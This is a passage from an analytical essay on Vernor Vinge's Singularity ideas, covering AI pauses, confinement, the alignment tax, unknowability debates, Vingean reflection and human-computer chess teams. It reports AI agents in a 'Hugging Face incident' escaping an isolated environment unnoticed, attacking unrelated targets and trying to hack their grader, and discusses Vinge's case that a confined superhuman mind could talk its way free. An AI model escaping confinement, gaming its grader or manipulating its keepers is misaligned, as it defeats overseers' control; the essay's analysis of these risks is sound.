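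Thezvi also objects that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a one-sided pause, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. The same question applies to Vinge, whose argument is strong against a ban that lets some developers continue, but much weaker against an agreement that every party can check and enforce. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. In the two-developer example, regulation provides the penalty for racing. A government can impose that penalty within its own country, but not on every other country.

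Verifying an agreement is difficult too. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers access similar to that of employees since mid-October. Thezvi says the companies haven't provided everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Vinge never discussed how rivals might verify an agreement, although his claim about bans holds only if they can't.

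Congress may provide a firmer test of Vinge's view. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the ban became law, Vinge would expect the work to move abroad. His broader claim, that whatever can happen will, is almost impossible to refute, because someone might still build the machine after any delay.

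### Could people keep it confined?

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence would arrive soon and would threaten the human position. But Drexler argued that people could confine it physically or bind it with rules, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge described this proposal as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

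Vinge thought physical confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years to plan, he argued, the prisoner could surely offer "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. If the masters spent one hour considering a message, the prisoner would have about 114 years to prepare the next one.

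More time to think doesn't provide more facts, so a prisoner who knows little about the masters could plan for a century and still guess wrong. The stronger part of Vinge's argument is that people would build a superhuman mind because they wanted its advice. Ignoring that advice would defeat the purpose, but if they acted on advice they couldn't fully understand, they would have no sure way to recognise the harmful part.

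In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment without anyone noticing, according to the newsletter Telling the Future. This supports Vinge's doubts about confinement in practice, but not his explanation for them, because the agents were not superhuman minds that had persuaded their keepers to let them go. The escape shows that confinement can fail well before machines reach that level. Companies also have commercial reasons not to isolate their systems, and Anthropic already uses its models to write most of its code.

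### Are safe machines less able?

The alternative is to build rules into the machine, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", so human competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

A rule can only remove options, so it can lower the best available score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If a machine can do a job in three ways, which score 10, 8 and 5, forbidding the best method lowers the top score by 2 points, while forbidding the worst has no effect on it. Vinge's claim is plausible because nobody can list every dangerous action in advance, and rules broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers would probably exclude many useful actions too.

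AI researchers now call this loss the cost of alignment, or the alignment tax. It can take the form of a less capable product, or of the time and money needed to make the product safe. For Anthropic, it has recently been mostly time and staff. The company delayed its next model, moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to add more than 100, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These measures slow the company down, but they don't show that the finished model will be less able, which is what Vinge claimed. A direct test would compare versions of the same model, with and without the safeguards, on the same work.

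Competition also doesn't reward ability alone. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task, and few customers would pay for that, so up to a point a safer system is also a better product. But the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them, presumably to improve their results, so a developer who looked only at test scores might have preferred the dangerous behaviour.

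Amodei goes further and argues that safety can be a competitive advantage. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Karpf, no admirer of Amodei, agrees that Anthropic is winning the AI race at the moment, which counts against the idea that the market always favours the least careful company.

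That success doesn't refute Vinge, because he was talking about rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages others to do the same. If he is right, nobody has yet accepted the full disadvantage that Vinge expected such rules to bring. Diario TI reports that Amodei doesn't trust voluntary measures either, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. Vinge made a similar point about competition, but Amodei thinks a law could solve the problem.

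Vinge says little about another approach, giving the machine good aims. A rule restrains a machine that might otherwise do harm, but a machine that cared about people wouldn't want to harm them. Minsky had discussed the danger of badly chosen goals in his afterword to "True Names" nine years earlier. Vinge remarks only that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from creatures that fought to survive, and he doesn't explain how to make it so.

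Researchers still haven't solved this problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to spend much of the time gained by a slowdown on aligning models with human values and studying what happens inside them. But Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, has said that researchers are "not clearly on track" to solve alignment, according to Telling the Future. Vinge's omission matters for his argument about rivals because good aims might limit an AI's abilities far less than strict rules would, though they wouldn't necessarily be easier to achieve.

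### Extinction and servitude

Vinge thought the Singularity might turn out "pretty bad" if people could neither prevent nor control it. Physical extinction was one possibility. He repeated Drexler's joke that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But he thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and he asked readers to think about the different ways people treat animals.

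Vinge expected the world after the Singularity to have plenty of uses for minds of roughly human intelligence. Some might control machinery, and others might do low-level work inside a much larger mind. A few might do nothing but process signals, making them "more like whales than humans". Others might seem very human but be so devoted to one task that they would be put in a mental hospital today. These minds might be the closest thing left to human beings, even if none of them were flesh and blood.

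Vinge's fear must be partly about the loss of freedom and of a rounded life, since he doesn't claim that these minds would suffer, and a mind designed for one task might even enjoy it. He also doesn't explain why a superhuman mind would use a human-level servant when a simpler program might do the job without any awareness. The scenario depends on his assumption that human-level minds would be the most efficient or best tools for some work.

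Vinge's fear that something like a person could become a servant is also uncomfortably close to one of his pleasant fantasies. Just before discussing these dangers, he called Asimov's idea of obedient robots "a wonderful one". He imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's abilities, who could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free.

### The best case

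Vinge then asked what people would want if they could design the Singularity. He hoped that humans would become their own successors, so that the new minds would remember where they came from and commit fewer injustices. He proposed ways of amplifying human intelligence to bring this about, though he admitted that he couldn't show they were safer. In the future he hoped for, people who chose to stay unchanged would be treated kindly, and might even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live for as long as the universe allowed.

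Even here, the unchanged people might have only "the appearance" of being in charge. Vinge doesn't discuss whether this kindness would be deceptive, or whether those people would mind if they found out.

Long life troubled Vinge more. He argued that a mind whose capacity never grows can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". This makes more sense as a claim about experience than about exact mental states. Someone with limited memory and fixed abilities would forget old interests, take them up again and have much the same thoughts about them. Exact repetition would take far longer than a few thousand years, because even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a human brain surely has far more than 300 bits.

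The mind must therefore grow, and Vinge wondered what "fellow-feeling" it could have, once great enough, with the soul it had been at the beginning. Even slow growth would create this problem. A mind that became 1 per cent more capable each year would be about 21,000 times as capable after a thousand years. It might care very much about the nearly identical self of a year earlier, but this concern need not extend back to the original self. But adults often feel tenderness towards the children they once were, despite understanding far more. Vinge gives no reason why growth must destroy this feeling, so his worry is serious but does not prove that the original person would be lost.

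In 1998 Vinge wrote that he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater. He didn't object to that or see it as a reason to refuse immortality. He was only pointing out that the goal was different from what people had supposed.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

In considering whether humanity's more powerful successors might treat people gently or harshly, Vinge turned to Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He called it wonderful and paradoxical, and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it. The Roman philosopher Seneca, who owned slaves, gave masters much the same advice, so a person can accept the rule without giving up power over others.

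The paradox, for Vinge, is that "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The ordinary Golden Rule often benefits those who follow it, because someone you treat well may later treat you well. A chimpanzee can't do much to return human kindness, and a superhuman machine has no obvious reason to reward people for what they did for chimpanzees. If the hierarchy of minds had no known top, a superhuman mind that expected to meet a greater one might have a reason to support a custom of kindness, provided the greater mind cared how the lesser one had behaved.

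Vinge suggested a more modest benefit. If humans managed to follow the rule, their example would be some evidence that such kindness toward weaker creatures is plausible in the universe. But humans would be only one example, and a species that evolved to care for its young may be a poor guide to a machine that did not. Human treatment of animals so far is also not encouraging.

### Beyond good and evil?

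Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to be able to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink themselves to suit the problem at hand. He thought this fit some of people's happiest dreams in some ways, since minds could truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries. In other ways it was "a lot like the worst case", because a mind that can join a larger one can also become a specialised part of it.

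He therefore concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate and unchanging minds joined by slow communication. In a piece for the 1996 British national science fiction convention, he compared the future to a world of business corporations, which compete, merge and break up, usually without killing anyone. Minds might do the same, and the losers' knowledge would survive. He thought such a world would be frightening, because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but not necessarily cruel.

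This is a reasonable argument against some moral ideas. Promises, punishment and property all depend on knowing who is who, and they would need rethinking if people could merge and split. It is a much weaker argument against good and evil in general, because a mind that changes its boundaries might still suffer, or be forced into a merger it didn't want. Vinge expected some kind of ethics to survive, perhaps including Good's rule, and he used ordinary moral language when he called one outcome bad and another kind. The people alive at the transition would also still be separate minds, so ordinary ideas of harm would apply to what happened to them.

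## Can anyone describe a mind greater than our own?

Vinge claimed that people could not understand the world after the Singularity, yet he wrote in some detail about minds that merge, split and change size. This conflict was hardest to avoid in his fiction, because a novel needs characters and events and cannot simply stop, as an essay can, at what he called the "opaque wall" across the future. Vinge had already learned from Campbell's refusal how hard it was to sell a story with a superhuman hero, and his novels mostly approach such minds indirectly.

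### Missing the event

The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) have machines that create "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops for a chosen period. Someone who enters a bobble for a century feels no time pass and has no way back. People whose bobbles burst after a certain date in the twenty-third century find nobody left on Earth. The clues fit an alien attack, but they also fit a Singularity that turned humanity into something else.

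Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple with very advanced equipment, have spent fifty million years gathering survivors. They hope to restart civilisation and eventually reach a Singularity of their own. Then someone tampers with their computers so that Marta is left behind when everyone else jumps forward, and she dies alone on an empty planet. Yelén asks Wil Brierson, a detective from a less advanced period, to find the killer. He also asks the suspects what they think happened to the human race. He solves the murder, but nobody can prove what caused humanity's disappearance.

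Vinge conveys the approach of the Singularity through the survivors' equipment. Those who left later have far better machines, and near the end even a slightly later departure made a large difference. The reader can see that progress was accelerating but never sees where it led. Another survivor, Della Lu, has explored the galaxy for thousands of years and found traces of two alien civilisations that vanished in a similar way. Her findings make a Singularity more plausible, but she has no proof either.

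Hal Finney, a programmer who first came across Vinge's idea in this novel, noticed that the character who had lived closest to the event described technology resembling telepathy that was joining people into a group mind, rather than an advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, agreed with him in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. Yudkowsky thought intelligence amplification suited stories because it is slow, since people have to improve the technology before it can improve them. He added that a writer who wanted a mind of pure AI needed "a great big Zone".

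### Physics that limits thought

He was referring to *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which divides the galaxy into four Zones of Thought with different laws of physics.

| Zone | Position | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | around the galactic centre | Only minimal intelligence. A human crew would become unable to operate its ship |
| Slow Zone | next outward, including Earth | Human intelligence, but no true AI and no travel faster than light |
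| Beyond | farther out | AI, and travel and communication faster than light |
| Transcend | outermost | Superhuman minds, called Powers |

A civilisation in the Beyond that reaches a Singularity becomes a Power and moves to the Transcend, where its activities are a mystery to everyone else. This lets Vinge put galactic trade, space battles and superhuman minds in one book, because the Powers live where the main characters can't follow. Vinge later called the Zones "a playing field" on which he could try out different possibilities.

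The plot begins when human researchers open an ancient archive at the edge of the Transcend and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. Two ships try to escape, and the Blight destroys one. The other carries children and, unknown to most of those involved, a weapon against the Blight. It lands on a remote planet near the Slow Zone. Another Power, Old One, rebuilds a man named Pham Nuwen from the remains of a wrecked spaceship as its agent. The Blight kills Old One, which passes some of its knowledge to Pham as it dies. Pham uses the weapon, which pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years. This destroys the Blight, but also wrecks thousands of civilisations and kills trillions.

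Vinge never has to narrate a Power's thoughts. Readers see what the Powers do and hear from Pham, who has a human mind and often doesn't understand what Old One put in it. A Power may even have made the Zones, but the characters can't tell. In his 1998 comments, Vinge used the Zones to illustrate how people might mistake a superhuman creation for "just another force of nature".

The most fully described strange minds in the book are the Tines, doglike creatures on the planet where the children land. A single Tine is not very bright, but a pack of them thinks as one person of roughly human intelligence, and the person changes as members die and others replace them. Vinge could show this from the inside because the Tines' minds are structured differently from ours but are not greater. Hanson cited them as an example of how thinking about minds in general can help people imagine unfamiliar ones.

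### A civilisation that never built AI

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place about 20,000 years earlier, entirely in the Slow Zone. The characters don't know that the Zones exist, only that people have tried for thousands of years to build strong AI and have always failed. Vinge had described such a future the year before the novel appeared, one in which technical progress levels off within a few hundred years and people remember our time as the "era of failed dreams".

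Two human fleets, one of traders and the other from a dictatorship called the Emergency, reach a planet inhabited by intelligent spiders. The Emergents attack the traders and take control of the survivors. The Emergents can manipulate a virus in a person's brain to make the victim care about only one speciality, a condition they call Focus. By linking Focused people to ordinary computers, they get translation, surveillance and engineering far better than any program in their world could provide.

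Focused people aren't superhuman in Vinge's sense, because they surpass others only at their own task. They are close to the specialised servants he had feared in the 1993 essay, except that human masters own them. In the book, Vinge substitutes this slavery for superhuman intelligence, and people create it without the help of a greater mind. He can describe the Focused from the outside and, when one of them recovers, let that person talk about the experience.

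Vinge also warns that an account of an alien mind can make sense because the writer has replaced whatever did not. The spiders have English-sounding names, homely habits and a family life that seems familiar. He eventually reveals that this version of them owes much to the Focused human translators, who chose terms their listeners would understand. The Blight, which behaves much like a human conqueror, may have been made understandable in the same way.

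### Unknowable, or only harder to understand?

In 1998 Hanson organised a written symposium on Vinge's idea, followed by two weeks of open debate on the Extropians email list. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* republished the symposium in 2013. Vinge observed that the most common objection was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, not because of how much smarter people are. Humans have a general language and several sciences of mind, so they could probably understand an explanation of even an unfamiliar kind of mind. He added that groups already understand and manage things too complicated for any one member.

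Damien Sullivan made a similar argument from computing. A computer with little memory differs from one with a lot in speed and capacity, but both are general-purpose machines, unlike a wristwatch. He thought people were general-purpose too, and could understand anything a superhuman mind understood if they had enough time and data. But if a mind a million times faster than ours spent one day on an argument, a person who needed just as many steps would take about 2,700 years to follow it. Yudkowsky had already suggested, in a 1996 exchange, that a Power might casually invent things that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to trace. Sullivan may be right about what people could understand in principle, but that would be little help to people who had to make a decision soon.

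The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished predicting what superhuman minds would do from imagining what it would be like to be one. People might predict much of such a mind's behaviour, especially if they knew what it valued, even if they never grasped its experiences. He also thought that literal unpredictability would make trying to bring about a good Singularity pointless, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Physics also prevents any mind, however intelligent, from doing certain things, such as copying an unknown quantum state.

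Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had also become more sympathetic to the idea that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, because most of its thinking would happen below consciousness. This makes it easier to imagine talking with one, but its decisions would not be much easier to check, since it might be as unable to explain its intuitions as people are to explain theirs.

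Vinge also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the transition were slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". But he still held the strong claim at 63, when he told Reason that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

### Insects and economists

Fifteen posts from the list debate survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). On 7 September, early in the debate, Finney responded to the argument that people would understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects seem to understand nothing about people. He replied that insects probably don't understand anything in our sense of the word, but have a simple model of the world built into their instincts. He thought that model worked fairly well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including some people who would have caught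 them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have done very well out of living with us.

Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. This is a convincing reply to the claim that nothing could be predicted, but his examples are a little too comforting. Natural selection shaped the butterfly's instincts over a very long time, and we don't see the species whose instincts failed because they died out. An instinct to flee large animals is also useless when a farmer drains the meadow. People facing a superhuman mind for the first time would have had no such time to adapt.

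Hanson thought the tools of social science could do better than instinct. He had argued with other members of the list about this in July 1998. Hanson (1998) asked whether a forecast about 2098 made in 1998 would be no better than one made in 1898. One member answered "Essentially, yes", if 2098 came after the Singularity, because the laws of physics would exclude so little. Hanson replied that a forecaster can become more accurate without excluding anything. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, someone who gives 20 per cent to the one that happens has done better than someone who gives every outcome 10 per cent, though both thought it unlikely. In a passage that McCluskey (1998) quoted, Hanson said that knowledge of the future improves gradually and that he saw no cliff beyond which we know nothing.

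Dan Clemmensen, another member, thought it impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do within the laws of physics. Hanson (1998) answered that Clemmensen probably couldn't calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Clemmensen said he could look that up or ask an expert. There were no experts on superintelligence to ask, which weakens Hanson's comparison. When Hanson offered one of his own mathematical papers as an example of what was possible, Clemmensen (1998) called it well reasoned but objected that it relied on unsupported assumptions about a superintelligence's design and goals.

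Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, illustrates what economics can offer. In its model, the supply of and demand for investment determine how fast the economy grows. In the familiar, slow mode, human impatience limits investment, since people want a reward for putting off consumption. In the fast mode, the world's total wealth limits investment. Based on historical trends, Hanson thought the change to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half. The fast mode doesn't depend on how patient humans are, so the model could still apply when the investors aren't human. However, it describes only how quickly wealth would grow, not what its owners would do with it.

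Moravec argued from selection that whatever expands fastest comes to dominate. This argument requires even less information about motives, but it does require variety and competition. A single mind without rivals could do as it liked, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be many independent competitors.

### Vinge joins the debate

According to Hanson (1998), *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Vinge had warned that his university duties might keep him from saying much. On the first day of the selected posts, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he still liked the word. Hanson found the milder claim hard to object to and wanted to argue about timing instead.

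On 16 September, Vinge repeated that he was making only two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand. He said these claims left completely open what the world would be like after the Singularity, so he could consider some scenarios more likely than others without contradicting himself. One scenario was "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually form a single global organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at the 1982 AI conference had thought this version of the Singularity happened centuries ago. Sullivan said much the same on the list, arguing that companies and markets already produce things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands.

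Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle". He had hoped for a specific theory to test, and now thought that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This summary is slightly unfair, because Vinge also made a claim about understanding. But Hanson was right that the milder claim is very hard to test, because Vinge never said how much less understandable progress would have to become, or to whom.

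The second question came up again when another member, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the Singularity was really a horizon. As people's intelligence grew, they would see farther, so they would never reach it. On 19 September Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He still preferred the word "Singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. A horizon also implies that the same traveller keeps moving towards it. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call that merely enhancing the embryo, but he thought the change was too great for that description.

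Vinge therefore accepted that the future after the singularity is unknowable only to people whose minds remain unenhanced. This is a considerable concession, because it makes unknowability depend on how one mind compares with another rather than on the future itself, although it doesn't help unmodified people understand that future.

### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky had defended unknowability more fiercely than Vinge did. Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay meant to emphasize "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and the futility of discussing life after the Singularity. His message *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* explains where this view came from. In it, he recalled finding Vinge's sentence about the world passing beyond our understanding in a library copy of *True Names*, and knowing at once how he would spend his life.

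His best argument, made in Hanson's symposium, was that people imagining the future change a few details and leave the rest as it is, without noticing how much they have assumed. Ordinary expectations about how people behave come from evolution, familiar physics and conflicts between creatures like us, and he doubted that any of these would survive superintelligence. He proposed that an argument about life after the Singularity should still work if someone programmed it into an AI that had no human assumptions. This test is a good way to catch hidden assumptions, but it would not rule out every prediction, because some reasoning about logic, physics or competition might pass.

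Yudkowsky's own predictions are evidence of this. In his reply to Finney on 8 September 1998, *Re: Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, he reduced the issue to three questions. Would superintelligences still need matter and energy enough to want our atoms? Would they value humans? If so, would they upgrade us by force? If they wanted the atoms and did not value us, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said the arguments changed every month. Although he could not predict the answers, he could predict much of what would follow from each.

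Three days later, Yudkowsky distinguished unknowability as a philosophical argument from unknowability as "a cognitive fact". He thought people could not settle the matter by exchanging analogies, and should instead discuss specific designs or the models in particular novels, including *Marooned in Realtime* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. This was good advice, because goldfish, insects and flatworms can illustrate almost any view about superhuman minds, depending on which of their failures one emphasises. Yudkowsky continued to list unknowability among the features of his own version of the Singularity, but that same year he published *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", about what life after the Singularity might be like.

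### Predicting a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky later developed a more precise idea, which he named Vingean uncertainty. Suppose a club chess player is about to play the world champion. The club player can't predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could always predict them in time could play them and be just as strong. But the club player can confidently predict that the champion will win.

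The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to compare players, puts a number on this confidence. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. If the champion has a rating of 2,800 and the club player 1,600, d is 1,200 and the expected score is about 0.999. The champion should take roughly 999 points from a thousand games, even if the club player guesses most of the moves wrong.

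A player who chooses moves by rolling dice is also unpredictable, but will almost certainly lose. The champion's moves surprise the club player because they are better than the ones the club player thought of. For the same reason, the programmers of a strong chess computer can expect it to beat them without knowing how.

"In time" matters here because someone with the program's code, a pencil and an extremely long life could work out every move by hand without becoming any better at chess in the ordinary sense. Vingean uncertainty is about what a weaker mind can foresee with the time and ability it has. It does not imply that a stronger mind's reasons are impossible to follow in principle, and players often understand a champion's move once someone explains it.

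The problem is recognisably the one that troubled Vinge as a young writer. An author can say in a sentence that a cleverer character's plan succeeds without knowing what the plan is, but can't write a scene in which the character explains it.

### Trusting a more intelligent successor

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied a version of the problem that arises when a machine designs a more intelligent machine. The first machine has to decide whether its successor will act safely, but it can't work out everything the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares called the reasoning this requires Vingean reflection. The usual model of a rational agent doesn't help, because it assumes the agent can already calculate the consequences of every option, including all of its successor's choices.

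Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on machines that rely on mathematical proof. Suppose the parent and the successor each take an action only if they can prove in the same formal system, T, that the action is safe. The parent may be able to show that the successor follows this rule without knowing which actions the successor will choose. To approve the successor, the parent must then infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

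A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks that seemingly harmless step. For any system T strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. If T could prove that conditional for every statement P, including "0 = 1", it would therefore prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, and the parent can't give its successor the blanket approval it needs.

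The parent could approve a successor that used a weaker system. But that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, so the chain would eventually run out, the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Researchers found several partial ways around the obstacle, each with drawbacks. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real machines would base all their behaviour on proofs, but used proofs as the best available formal model of reasoning about a mind in general terms. Their work clarified the difficulty without providing a method that engineers could use. At the 1993 symposium, Vinge had accepted that the makers of a mind would not understand it. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the makers to know at least that it would be safe.

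A strong claim of unknowability would rule out even that. The chess example shows that the claim is too strong, since a large gap in ability can make the result easier to predict while making the moves harder to predict. But the club player also knows the rules and knows that the champion wants to win. If the champion had secretly decided to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pleasing pattern, the rating formula would be useless. If a more intelligent mind also had unfamiliar goals, both its methods and the results would be hard to predict. Vinge's best case for unknowability therefore depends less on his goldfish comparison than on his suggestion that superhuman minds might merge and divide, because it would then be unclear whose goals to ask about.

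*A Fire Upon the Deep* fits this distinction well. Readers can't follow the Blight's reasoning, but they can predict that it will hunt the ship carrying the weapon against it, because Vinge makes clear that it wants to survive and rule. He doesn't say what most of the other Powers want, so readers can predict almost nothing about what those Powers will do.

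## Could people amplify their own intelligence instead?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be a safer way to reach the Singularity than building a separate artificial mind, because people would take part in the change themselves. He also thought it was very likely the easier way.

### Why it looked easier, and why he could not call it safer

Vinge reasoned that evolution had already solved "the hardest development problems" in people, so adding to a working mind ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building a machine to match it. He offered two precedents, which he admitted were conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms drives evolution.

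Vinge also thought intelligence amplification (IA) was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing, since any improvement in how people find and share information adds to their natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test. That claim applies to the person and computer together, and the person would be no more intelligent than before without the computer.

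The argument about evolution has a weakness. Someone who adds to a system needs to understand the part they are connecting to, and Vinge conceded that a fast link to the brain would require detailed knowledge of how vision works. Engineers, meanwhile, may not need to find out "what we really are" before they build a machine mind, as Vinge accepted in the symposium's panel discussion.

Vinge gave up the claim that intelligence amplification (IA) would be safer than AI. After reviewing his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Amplified people would also keep the instincts of ancestors for whom competition was deadly. Even a more equal version, in which the Internet wakes up along with all of humanity, can look like a nightmare,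 and Vinge cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* as an example. The objection about an elite also applies to AI, because the owners of a superhuman machine may become one too. Vinge's objections therefore leave IA without a proven safety advantage, but they don't show that it is more dangerous.

### What he wanted people to build

Most of Vinge's proposals were projects that a computer science department could have started right away in 1993. One was to let people steer searches normally left to machines, such as hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeatedly improving on the current one. He also wanted to combine artists' abilities more fully with those of computers, and to let users guide decision-support software as well as be guided by it.

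Vinge proposed using groupware, software that helps people work together, to treat a team on a local network as a single "combination organism" with its own rules of order. The software might separate members' expertise from their egos. He warned that in a political meeting, the software would strengthen whoever had written the rules.

Vinge also wanted people to have network access away from their desks, and he expected commerce to provide it. Smartphones now provide that access, though it is less clear whether they have made anyone more intelligent.

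Vinge had the highest hopes for the Internet. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without the help administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups that he called a "group mind". People still solve technical problems this way, but the Internet may have done more for AI than for IA, because developers trained large language models on the text people had put there. Vinge had expected that AI and IA would often find uses for each other's results.

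### Centaurs

Vinge's most testable proposal was to let teams of people and computers enter some chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". Garry Kasparov introduced such a contest in 1998, the year after he lost to the computer Deep Blue, possibly without knowing of Vinge's suggestion. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), each player in Kasparov's "advanced chess" used chess programs to extend his own analysis. In the later freestyle format, teams could combine several people and programs. Players called these partnerships centaurs.

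Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer alone, in a remark quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024). Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, writes that centaurs, or teams of humans and machines, outperformed the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008.

The move-by-move evidence is more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those tournaments with 849 by computers alone, using a stronger engine from 2013 to judge the moves. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose that engine's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the top places for average error size. Some of the computers had more time per game than the centaurs, so the second result is weaker evidence against the centaurs. The centaurs were probably at least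 as good as the engines of their day, but their superiority is less certain than Kasparov's remark suggests.

Any advantage shrank as engines improved. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research on conventional, centaur and engine tournaments which found that skill at chess came to predict success less well, while skill at choosing and tuning engines became more important. By 2024 programs were taking over the choice of engine too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that decides which engine to follow when they disagree. Shoresh trained a network to choose between a very strong engine and a program that imitates human players, and the network outdid an expert despite having no knowledge of chess.

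Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, shows where this leads. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses. One of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn one square, and still only drew. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player died suddenly, according to Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Ten of the other players shared the title.

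These draws show that none of these experts could contribute enough to win. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest this is because, when an engine is far better at choosing moves, a person has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. The draws don't prove that the human partner contributes nothing, because both sides had engines and perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway.

Chess also provides an example of a different kind of amplification. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better without the program's help. The sample was tiny, and nobody claims that the grandmasters caught up with AlphaZero, but teaching people new concepts is closer to making them more intelligent than lending them a workstation is.

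### Do teams beat the better partner?

A team can improve on the person without improving on the machine. If P is a score on some task, researchers distinguish two quantities:

augmentation = P(team) − P(human)

synergy = P(team) − the larger of P(human) and P(AI)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example from an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks.

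| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

They suspect that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

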